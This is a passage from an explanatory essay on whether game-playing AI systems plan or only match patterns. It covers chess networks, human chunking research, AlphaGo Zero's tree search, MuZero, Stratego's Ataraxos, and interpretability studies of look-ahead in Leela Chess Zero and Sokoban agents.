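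Strategy carried over less well. In ordinary game positions with extra pieces, agreement with Stockfish's first choice was 30.5 percent, compared with 56.3 percent in familiar positions. On the puzzles, agreement fell only from 70.5 to 67.7 percent, but a puzzle has one clearly best move, and the unfamiliar feature may be just an extra queen.

The low first-choice figure for Chess960 is weak evidence about strategy, because many opening moves are about equally good. The high top-ten figure is equally weak evidence. There are at most 20 legal moves at the start, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever moved a pawn only one square, so the top ten came from at most 12 moves.

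On the boards with many knights and rooks, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0 percent of the time and one of its top ten moves 13.8 percent of the time. Both figures are close to chance: by a rough count, White has about 65 legal moves on an average board of this kind, so a random choice would match the first choice about 1.5 percent of the time and one of the top ten about 15 percent. The first figure alone could understate how well the network played, since White is so far ahead that many moves must win, but the top-ten figure is low too. The network could still move the pieces correctly, but it seems to have been barely able to tell which moves were good.

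Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games against weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it finished 115 Elo points above the level 2 version. In Chess960 it finished 124 points below that version, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Most of this loss disappeared against opponents on Lichess, where the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess, above 48.5 percent of players, and 1571 in Chess960, above 42.9 percent. The researchers suggest that Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching, while people rely on memorized openings and patterns and so get worse at Chess960 too.

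In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time but came last against weakened versions of a chess program adapted for Horde. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. The researchers take the wins as Black as a sign that it adapted by recognizing that capturing pieces was useful. A simpler explanation is that capturing is usually good in ordinary chess. The network received only the board, with no indication that the aim had changed, whereas a person would normally learn the new rules before starting.

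It is unclear how far these findings apply to AlphaZero and its successors. This network was a mediocre player that learned by imitation, and a much stronger one trained through self-play might adapt better. But strength does not guarantee this, since even superhuman Go programs badly misjudge certain rare formations of stones.

### What chess masters remember

Psychologists explained human chess skill through pattern recognition long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters and weaker players considered about the same number of moves, but masters spotted good ones faster. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

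Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied three players, from a master to a novice. In one task, the players copied a position that stayed in view. In the other, they looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board in the first task and their long pauses in the second to work out which pieces they took in as a group, and found that the master's groups were larger.

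Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. They proposed that practice stores many chunks in long-term memory, so a master remembers a few familiar groups where a novice has to remember separate pieces. If so, masters should lose their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports that the large advantage did not carry over to such boards. A later computer model, described in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, predicted that experts would keep some of it, because even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance.

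The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Gobet's *Chunks* reports that Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin reached this number through computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation. The estimate also depends on how large a chunk is. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated the 1973 experiments, found that its masters used substantially larger chunks than the original master had. The number is therefore only a rough guide to how much a master has stored, and there is no obvious way to compare it with the number of weights in a network.

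Chunks can help players choose moves as well as remember positions. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* explains that some chunks are linked to information about which moves are likely to be good in a given type of position. This is close to what a policy network does. These links would also help explain how masters can play well with only five minutes for a whole game.

Human skill also depends on familiar positions. The same paper describes an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players did much better on positions from the openings they specialized in than on positions from other openings. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to reduce a grandmaster to the level of a master. The network's performance dropped much more on the positions with the knights and rooks, but the human test was also much milder, because every position came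 from ordinary chess.

So a program does not differ from a master just because it relies on learned patterns and plays worse where they do not fit. One reply is that masters also calculate what would happen after a move, and can reject a move that looked right at first. Psychologists disagree about how much calculation contributes to skill. Dennis Holding's SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge) gives it a larger role than the chunking theory does. *Expert Memory* compared both with two other theories and found that the chunking theory was consistent with most of the evidence, while a later version of it did best. But that evidence concerns how players remember positions, and a theory could be right about memory and still give calculation too small a role in choosing moves.

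In chunking theory, recognizing a pattern brings a plausible move to mind, which the player may then play or examine further. A network that plays its highest-rated move without computing what might follow skips this examination, which would make it qualitatively different from a master who calculates. This difference would not apply to AlphaGo as a whole, because its tree search examines the moves its policy network suggests.

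## What tree search adds in Go and chess

Looking ahead can overturn a first impression of a position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) shows this with the Greek gift, a well-known bishop sacrifice. In the example, the two sides have equal material and White seems to have a small advantage at most. But if White gives up a bishop to capture a pawn beside Black's king and then checks with a knight, every defence leads to checkmate or loses material. Those later positions are easy to judge, and they show that White's advantage in the first position is larger than it seemed.

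For decades, most chess programs used minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose their best move. Plaat explains that minimax tries every move because one that looks harmless can lead to a deep attack. Go has too many moves for this. With 250 choices per turn, looking one move ahead for each side means 62,500 sequences, and two moves each means almost 4 billion. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, examines only a sample of the moves. It worked much better than minimax in Go, but programs did not beat world champions until AlphaGo combined it with neural networks.

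### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that serves as both a policy network and a value network. Its value *v* lies between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each possible move. For each branch, it stores the probability the network originally gave the move (*P*), the number of times it has visited the move (*N*), and the average value of the positions those visits led to (*Q*).

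Silver and colleagues call each round of the search a simulation. It works as follows:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch from each position until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand: it adds a branch for every legal move from that position, with *N* and *Q* at zero.
3. Evaluate: the network processes the position once. Its move probabilities become the *P* values of the new branches, and its value *v* estimates who will win.
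4. Back up: the program returns along the path to the root, adds one visit to each move on it and includes *v* in each average. The sign of *v* alternates, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When its search time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often. The number of visits is more reliable than the average value, because a move visited only once may have a high average due to a single mistaken estimate.

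In the selection step, the most promising move *a* from position *s* is the one with the highest score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The first term is the move's average value so far. The second is a bonus for exploring the move, where *c* is a constant and the sum counts the visits to all moves from that position. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits that move. It grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so the program eventually returns to a rarely visited move unless the others look much better.

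The search can take a long time to try a move that the network rates as unlikely. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and *c* is 1, the bonus is only 0.04 after 1,600 simulations. The program will not have tried the move by then unless every alternative scores lower than 0.04. It can therefore miss an excellent move to which its network gives a very low probability.

### A small example

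Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without search, the program would play A. Let *c* be 1. All three scores are zero before the first simulation, so assume the search breaks the tie by starting with A, the most probable move.

The network estimates the position after move A at +0.2 for the player who is choosing. But the opponent has a strong reply, and the network estimates the positions after that reply at −0.4. It estimates every position after move B at +0.3. The table shows how the search proceeds from there.

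| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.28 | A | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | B | +0.3 |

Simulations 5 to 8 also try B. By the ninth, B's bonus has shrunk and A's has grown enough that the search tries A again, but the result is still bad. After ten simulations, B has seven visits, A has three and C has none, so the program plays B.

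The same network that preferred A produced every value in this example. The search reached a different answer because it also applied the network to positions after the opponent's reply, where the problem with A was easier to recognize.

### How search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero also searches during training, and its network learns from the results. In the example, the search gave 30 percent of its visits to A and 70 percent to B. Training would adjust the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to 0.3, 0.7 and 0, so that next time it would favour B immediately. For each position, training reduces the quantity

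(*z* − *v*)² − Σ_a *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *λ*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the final result of the game, *π* is the search's share of visits for each move, *p* is the network's probability for each move, and *θ* stands for all the weights. The first part measures how badly the network predicted the winner, and the second measures how far its move probabilities are from the search's. The third discourages large weights, which helps prevent memorization, and the constant *λ* controls its size. In the example, the second part starts at about 1.00 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network reproduces the search's probabilities exactly.

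The training then runs in a loop. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Meanwhile, a newer network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newer network plays 400 games against the best one, both using search, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent. With better first guesses to start from, the search finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

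A loop like this could just reinforce the network's existing preferences. To prevent that, the program mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities at the root. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, which makes the games more varied.

The network begins with random weights, so its first estimates are worthless and searching with them helps little. But the rules determine who has won each finished game. The network can learn from these results to judge positions near the end, and the search can then use those judgements to choose better moves earlier in the game.

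DeepMind (2017) said in its announcement that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher". More exactly, the network learns from itself and the search combined. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It matched the moves of human professionals 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first day of training. A network that learns from search can become better than the players in any collection of human games.

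Some of the patterns the network recognizes summarize what earlier searches found, which complicates the idea that it only recognizes patterns. A master may similarly remember the conclusion of an analysis without repeating it. The network could still be reproducing such conclusions without computing anything about future moves itself.

### How much strength comes from search

Silver and colleagues compared the full AlphaGo Zero with its network alone, which played the move with the highest probability. The full program, given five seconds per move, was rated 5,185 Elo, and the network alone was rated 3,055.

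Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody could check that directly, and ratings this far apart depend on results against players in between. Still, the gap is clearly very large, more than three times the 684 points between the network alone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the network should score about 37 percent against that version.

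The 2,130 points measure only what search adds during a game. The network had already learned from millions of moves chosen by search, so the comparison does not show how well AlphaGo Zero would play if it had never used search.

How much search adds also depends on how much the network has been trained. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs on boards of different sizes. Ten times as much training compute raised a program's rating by about 500 Elo, so doubling it adds about 150 points, enough for an expected score of 70 percent against the weaker program.

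On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. A program that examined 225 positions per move could give up search almost entirely in return for about 100 times as much training. According to Jones, improving a single move takes less computation through search than through training because search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play in every position. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), later work on Connect Four and Pentago found a similar relation between training and strength.

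The same trade-off between training and search may not hold for Go on a full-size board. A heavily trained network that plays as well as a tree search might look ahead internally, or it might have learned more patterns that make looking ahead unnecessary.

### Does searching rule out pattern matching?

A defender of AlphaGo Zero might argue that it is not a pattern matcher because it searches. This argument depends on the strict definition, under which a pattern matcher chooses a move without working out what would follow. It also depends on whether the search really works out what would follow, and whether this affects which move the program plays.

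In tree search, the program applies the exact rules of Go to sequences of moves, and the network evaluates the resulting positions. Those positions do not come from learned patterns, and the combined result can contradict the network's first answer. Doubters could reject the definition and call tree search pattern matching repeated many times, since nearly all its values come from the network. But "pattern matching" would then also include a chess master who calculates several moves ahead and judges the final position by experience, so the phrase would no longer distinguish the program from a person who reasons about a game.

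These systems are designed to work out what follows from a move, but their search covers very little of the game. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, too few to cover even the 62,500 ways that each side could make one move. The network's probabilities largely determine which lines the search examines, and the network also evaluates the positions at the end of those lines, so the search can fail to correct a serious error in the network. Examining only some lines still counts as looking ahead, and people do not examine every line either.

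If the search only confirmed the network's first choice, AlphaGo Zero's play would still come from pattern matching. The rating gap between playing with and without search shows that the search does change moves that matter. It does not show how often, because a few changes at critical moments could decide many games.

The argument therefore succeeds for AlphaGo Zero as a whole and for other programs that search in the same way. It shows nothing about the network on its own, or about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which do not use tree search. It also does not affect most other claims about these programs.

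People also combine recognition with calculation, but their calculation is much less orderly. Klein suggests they probably jump back and forth between moves, forget some and finally decide by instinct.

### What the programmers supplied

Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Its programmers had built in the search procedure, the rules, the layout of the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference.

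Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring method, and the board's grid and symmetries as knowledge they supplied. They leave out tree search because their list covers only knowledge about Go, which someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game. Marcus was counting everything the program did not learn, including tree search, so both descriptions are accurate.

Marcus argued that every learning system needs some built-in structure, that including it is not cheating, and that AI researchers should pay more attention to choosing it well. As evidence, he pointed to an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which had neither built-in game rules nor tree search. He suspected that it would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo owed part of its success to its additional structure. Although he was guessing about the Atari program, the gap in playing strength between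 AlphaGo Zero and its network without search supports his inference, at least for search.

Marcus thinks people probably learn to work through "if I go there, and you go there" by combining more basic abilities, such as a grasp of time, causes and other people's intentions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) notes that, unlike humans, AlphaGo and its successors could not learn tree search or the rules.

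DeepMind's MuZero partly answered this objection. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that learns its own model of a game instead of using the rules to work out future positions. It has three learned parts:

- *s*⁰ = *h*(observations) turns the board or screen into an internal state, a list of numbers.
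- (*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ) takes a state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
- (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ) gives move probabilities and a value for each state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

MuZero looks ahead by applying *g* once for each imagined move. Training compares its predictions for five steps with what happened in a game and with the results of earlier searches. The internal states only have to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, good moves and winners, so they don't have to resemble a board.

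MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its model of Go remained reliable in searches of up to ten seconds, about 100 times as long as those in training. A program can therefore learn what follows from a move well enough to plan at a superhuman level.

The same method, MuZero, also set a record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. He was partly right, since MuZero has extra machinery for learning a model, though it doesn't need to be given the rules.

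Search added much less in Atari than in Go. More simulations improved MuZero's scores only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing actions with the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". It is unclear from the scores whether this means the network looks ahead internally or just remembers which actions searches had favoured.

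MuZero's programmers still supplied its search procedure, a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaZero's. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves, but it did not discover for itself that considering them would help, so Marcus's point about search still holds.

MuZero and AlphaGo Zero do more than match patterns because they look ahead, even though their programmers supplied the search procedure. Since the programs did not learn that procedure in training, their victories are not evidence that self-play alone leads a system to discover planning.

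### Search when pieces are hidden

AlphaGo Zero's search requires the full current position, which players in many games cannot see. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. Gabriele Farina, who helped develop the Stratego program Ataraxos, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that realistic problems of this kind often have too many possibilities to check one by one.

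Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain how Ataraxos searches without listing every possible arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces. A belief network predicts what those pieces are. It learned this from self-play games, where the training program could compare its predictions with the real pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of plausible arrangements from this network. It then tries each candidate move on them and lets its move network play both sides for up to 40 further moves. The candidate's value, *Q*(*a*), is the average of the move network's estimates for the resulting positions.

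Ataraxos does not simply play the move with the highest value, since a predictable player would give away information. Instead, it makes one adjustment to the move network's probabilities, of the same kind as in training. The new probabilities *π* maximize

Σ_a *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − 0.02 · KL(*π*, *p*) − 0.002 · KL(*π*, *u*)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, *p* is the move network's original choice, and *u* is a nearly random way of playing. The formula favours moves with high values but penalizes large departures from what the network would have done. Ataraxos then picks its move at random according to *π*. This counts as tree search in the sense that it tries out sequences of moves outside the network, but it does not build a growing tree as AlphaGo Zero does.

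The Stratego program Ataraxos trained on 163 million self-play games, then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Its training cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, had trained on about 5.5 billion games without reaching the level of the best humans. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, notes that Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and that he could look for weaknesses throughout the series.

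Sokota and colleagues also measured how much the search contributed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Shorter search (10 moves ahead, one-fifth as many trials) | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search, with guesses that assume a random opponent | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search, with no penalty for departing from the network | 1.26 | 1,733 |

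In Stratego, Ataraxos's full search added 123 rating points, which gives an expected score of about 67 percent against the network alone. This is far smaller than the gap in Go, but the two are not directly comparable. Good Stratego players have to randomize, which tends to bring ratings closer together, and Ataraxos's search makes only a single adjustment to the network's probabilities.

The network was also very strong by itself. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, a network trained the same way beat three of the four top-ranked players without search. Its closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and three draws. With search, the program then beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and five draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style. Two 50-game series are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

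The last row of the table shows that search does not always improve on pattern recognition. When Ataraxos looks ahead, its move network chooses the opponent's moves, and its belief network predicts the opponent's pieces as if the opponent were another copy of Ataraxos. Without the penalty, the search chose moves that exploited peculiarities of the move network but did not work against other opponents, and it finished 362 points below the network alone.

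## Whether the networks look ahead without search

Chess and Stratego networks can beat very strong players without search. Researchers have studied the internals of such networks, mainly Leela Chess Zero and programs that play the puzzle game Sokoban, to find out whether they look ahead internally or only recognize the moves that a search would favour.

### Three ways to look inside a network

When a network evaluates a position, each layer produces numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The version of Leela used in most of this research has 15 layers, numbered from 0, and 109 million weights. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 components called attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for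 every ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

Researchers probe a network by training a small, simple model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's activations, such as a move that comes later in the game. If the probe succeeds, the activations may contain the fact in an easily readable form. But the probe might have computed the fact itself, so researchers also train probes on the board position alone or on the activations of a network with random weights, and compare the results. Even if the probe does better on the trained network, that network may not use the fact when it chooses a move.

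Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn removed. Then they run the original again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the copy. If the network now gives the right move a lower probability, the replaced activations held information it used. Researchers usually measure the change in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that probability. A drop of 1.5 takes *p* from 50 to 18 percent. In a simpler variant called ablation, researchers set some activations or attention weights to zero.

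The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after an earlier layer. Researchers skip the later layers and pass the intermediate activations directly to the part of the network that produces move probabilities.

### Signs of future moves in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead when its tree search is off. A network has little need to look ahead in easy positions, so the team chose hard ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves (so the third is the player's second). They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also removed those that the full network got wrong, since there was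 no reason to expect it to have worked out the right line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should need information about h4, where the third move lands.

To test this with activation patching, the team searched for small changes to each board that strongly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Simple rules of thumb should mostly miss such changes. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 percent. The team also patched the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching even the one with the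 largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The location of the effect also changed from layer to layer. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the final layers.

Head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry some of this information back from the future move to the present one. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

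Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The team identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To work out what a rook could do from h4, the network might use the rook heads, even though no rook is there yet. To test this, the team blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece making that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still process the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

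Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, given the first move's. It scores each square *y* by comparing its activations, *h*ᵧ, with those of the first move's landing square, *h*₁:

score(*y*) = (*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*₁)

Here *U* and *V* are learned tables of weights. The probe's highest-scoring square was correct in 92 percent of the puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

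All of these results come from an unusual set of positions, because selecting hard puzzles left the team with many sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47 percent before the selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is surprising because a person calculating the line would have to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

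*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied longer lines in the same network. In most types of puzzle, the landing square of the fifth move also affected the choice of the first move. For the seventh move, the player's fourth, a probe did better than on a random network, but its accuracy was low, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. A limit is expected because the network computes its move in 15 layers, whereas a tree search can look further ahead given more time.

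The mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and no single head stands out when the first three moves all land on different squares. But this head responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they involve moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a single general method that works at several distances.

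Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally divided between two good first moves. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to consider more than one continuation, but Cruz says the experiments cannot determine whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

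### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even if Leela's network looks ahead, it doesn't always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the same network and ran a tournament between its layers, with each layer playing the moves it would choose.

| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
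| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The network gains more than half of its strength after layer 10, but the later layers also lose some correct answers. The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer would have played the right move but the full network does not. To be counted as forgotten, a puzzle also had to be one where the network gave each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. Using the same kind of selection as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

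The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. The 87.3 percent figure is partly due to the selection of hard puzzles, which favours sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57 percent of the forgotten puzzles and 26 percent of the solved ones involved a sacrifice. Some of the errors look elementary, since the correct line ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

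A middle layer could get some of these puzzles right by luck. For example, a layer biased toward checks will solve puzzles that begin with one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

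They also tested forgotten puzzles where patching had found signs of look-ahead and the network still ranked the right move first after layer 13. When they set the key attention weight in head 12 of layer 12 to zero, the right move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, so look-ahead through this head decided the answer in those cases. In the others, the network may have used other heads or found the move without looking ahead.

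The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To measure it, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score a position for things like king safety and threats. If *c* is one of these scores, a layer's preference for it is the average change it would produce by choosing moves according to its own probabilities:

Δ*c* = Σₘ *π*(*m*) [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(position now)]

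Here *π*(*m*) is the layer's probability for move *m*. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference caused the errors, the researchers steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations after layer 13, chosen to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On puzzles from the general set that the researchers had not used to choose the steering strength, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

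These results support the idea that caution overrides look-ahead, but steering may also have helped simply by making the network bolder. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice or an attack, so a bolder player will solve more puzzles even without seeing further ahead. In the general set, steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. It solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 240 of the 519 had no earlier solution to recover.

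The training objective doesn't explain the errors either. Like AlphaGo Zero's, Leela's network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. Training would have rewarded the solutions, but these positions probably never came up in it. The network apparently learned a preference that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't fit.

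Both sides of the dispute can use these findings. Someone who believes that the network looks ahead can point out that information about the right line is present and affects the network's probabilities even when it plays the wrong move. A doubter can reply that the final choice depended on a general preference for safety, which is the kind of shallow judgement that "pattern matching" suggests, and that the network's internal look-ahead is much less reliable than an explicit search. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the same network rated the player's winning chances higher in the position after the right move than in the position after the move it chose, so trying out just those two moves would usually have been enough to correct the mistake.

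### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without a search procedure or a model of the game. Their best-known design has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It also carries activations from one action to the next so that, unlike Leela's network, it can continue a computation over several evaluations. It solved 99 percent of easy levels outside its training set.

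The team judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and make good use of extra time. When they made the program stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5 percent more medium-difficulty levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. These results suggest planning, but a set of rules of thumb that needed several passes to settle on an answer might behave similarly.

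In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this type. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone.

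Combined over the whole board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some examples, a longer route that works replaces a direct but impossible one. When the team made the program wait for five steps, the plans they read out became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

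To find out whether the program follows these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in the other, the player could push a box along a short or a long route to its target. The program normally took the short route. The team then added numbers from the trained probes to the network's activations, so that the network represented squares on the short route as ones it would never use and the start of the long route as part of its plan. As a control, they added similar numbers from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of levels that the program then solved by the long route.

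| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Control | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Control | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The controls for walking succeeded surprisingly often, but the real changes succeeded much more often. The team also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from extra time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to improve its plans.

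Bush and colleagues changed plans only in simple, hand-made levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations sent a box in a chosen new direction 49.3 percent of the time. When the researchers tried every alternative direction, at least one worked 82.5 percent of the time. If they forced a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one.

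The program also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at the same stage of other games. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that it had learned in training to delay until its plan was ready.

The researchers distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several plans, estimating the outcome of each, and choosing the best. They found no such estimates inside the network, and the levels that needed more waiting were not the ones in which a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

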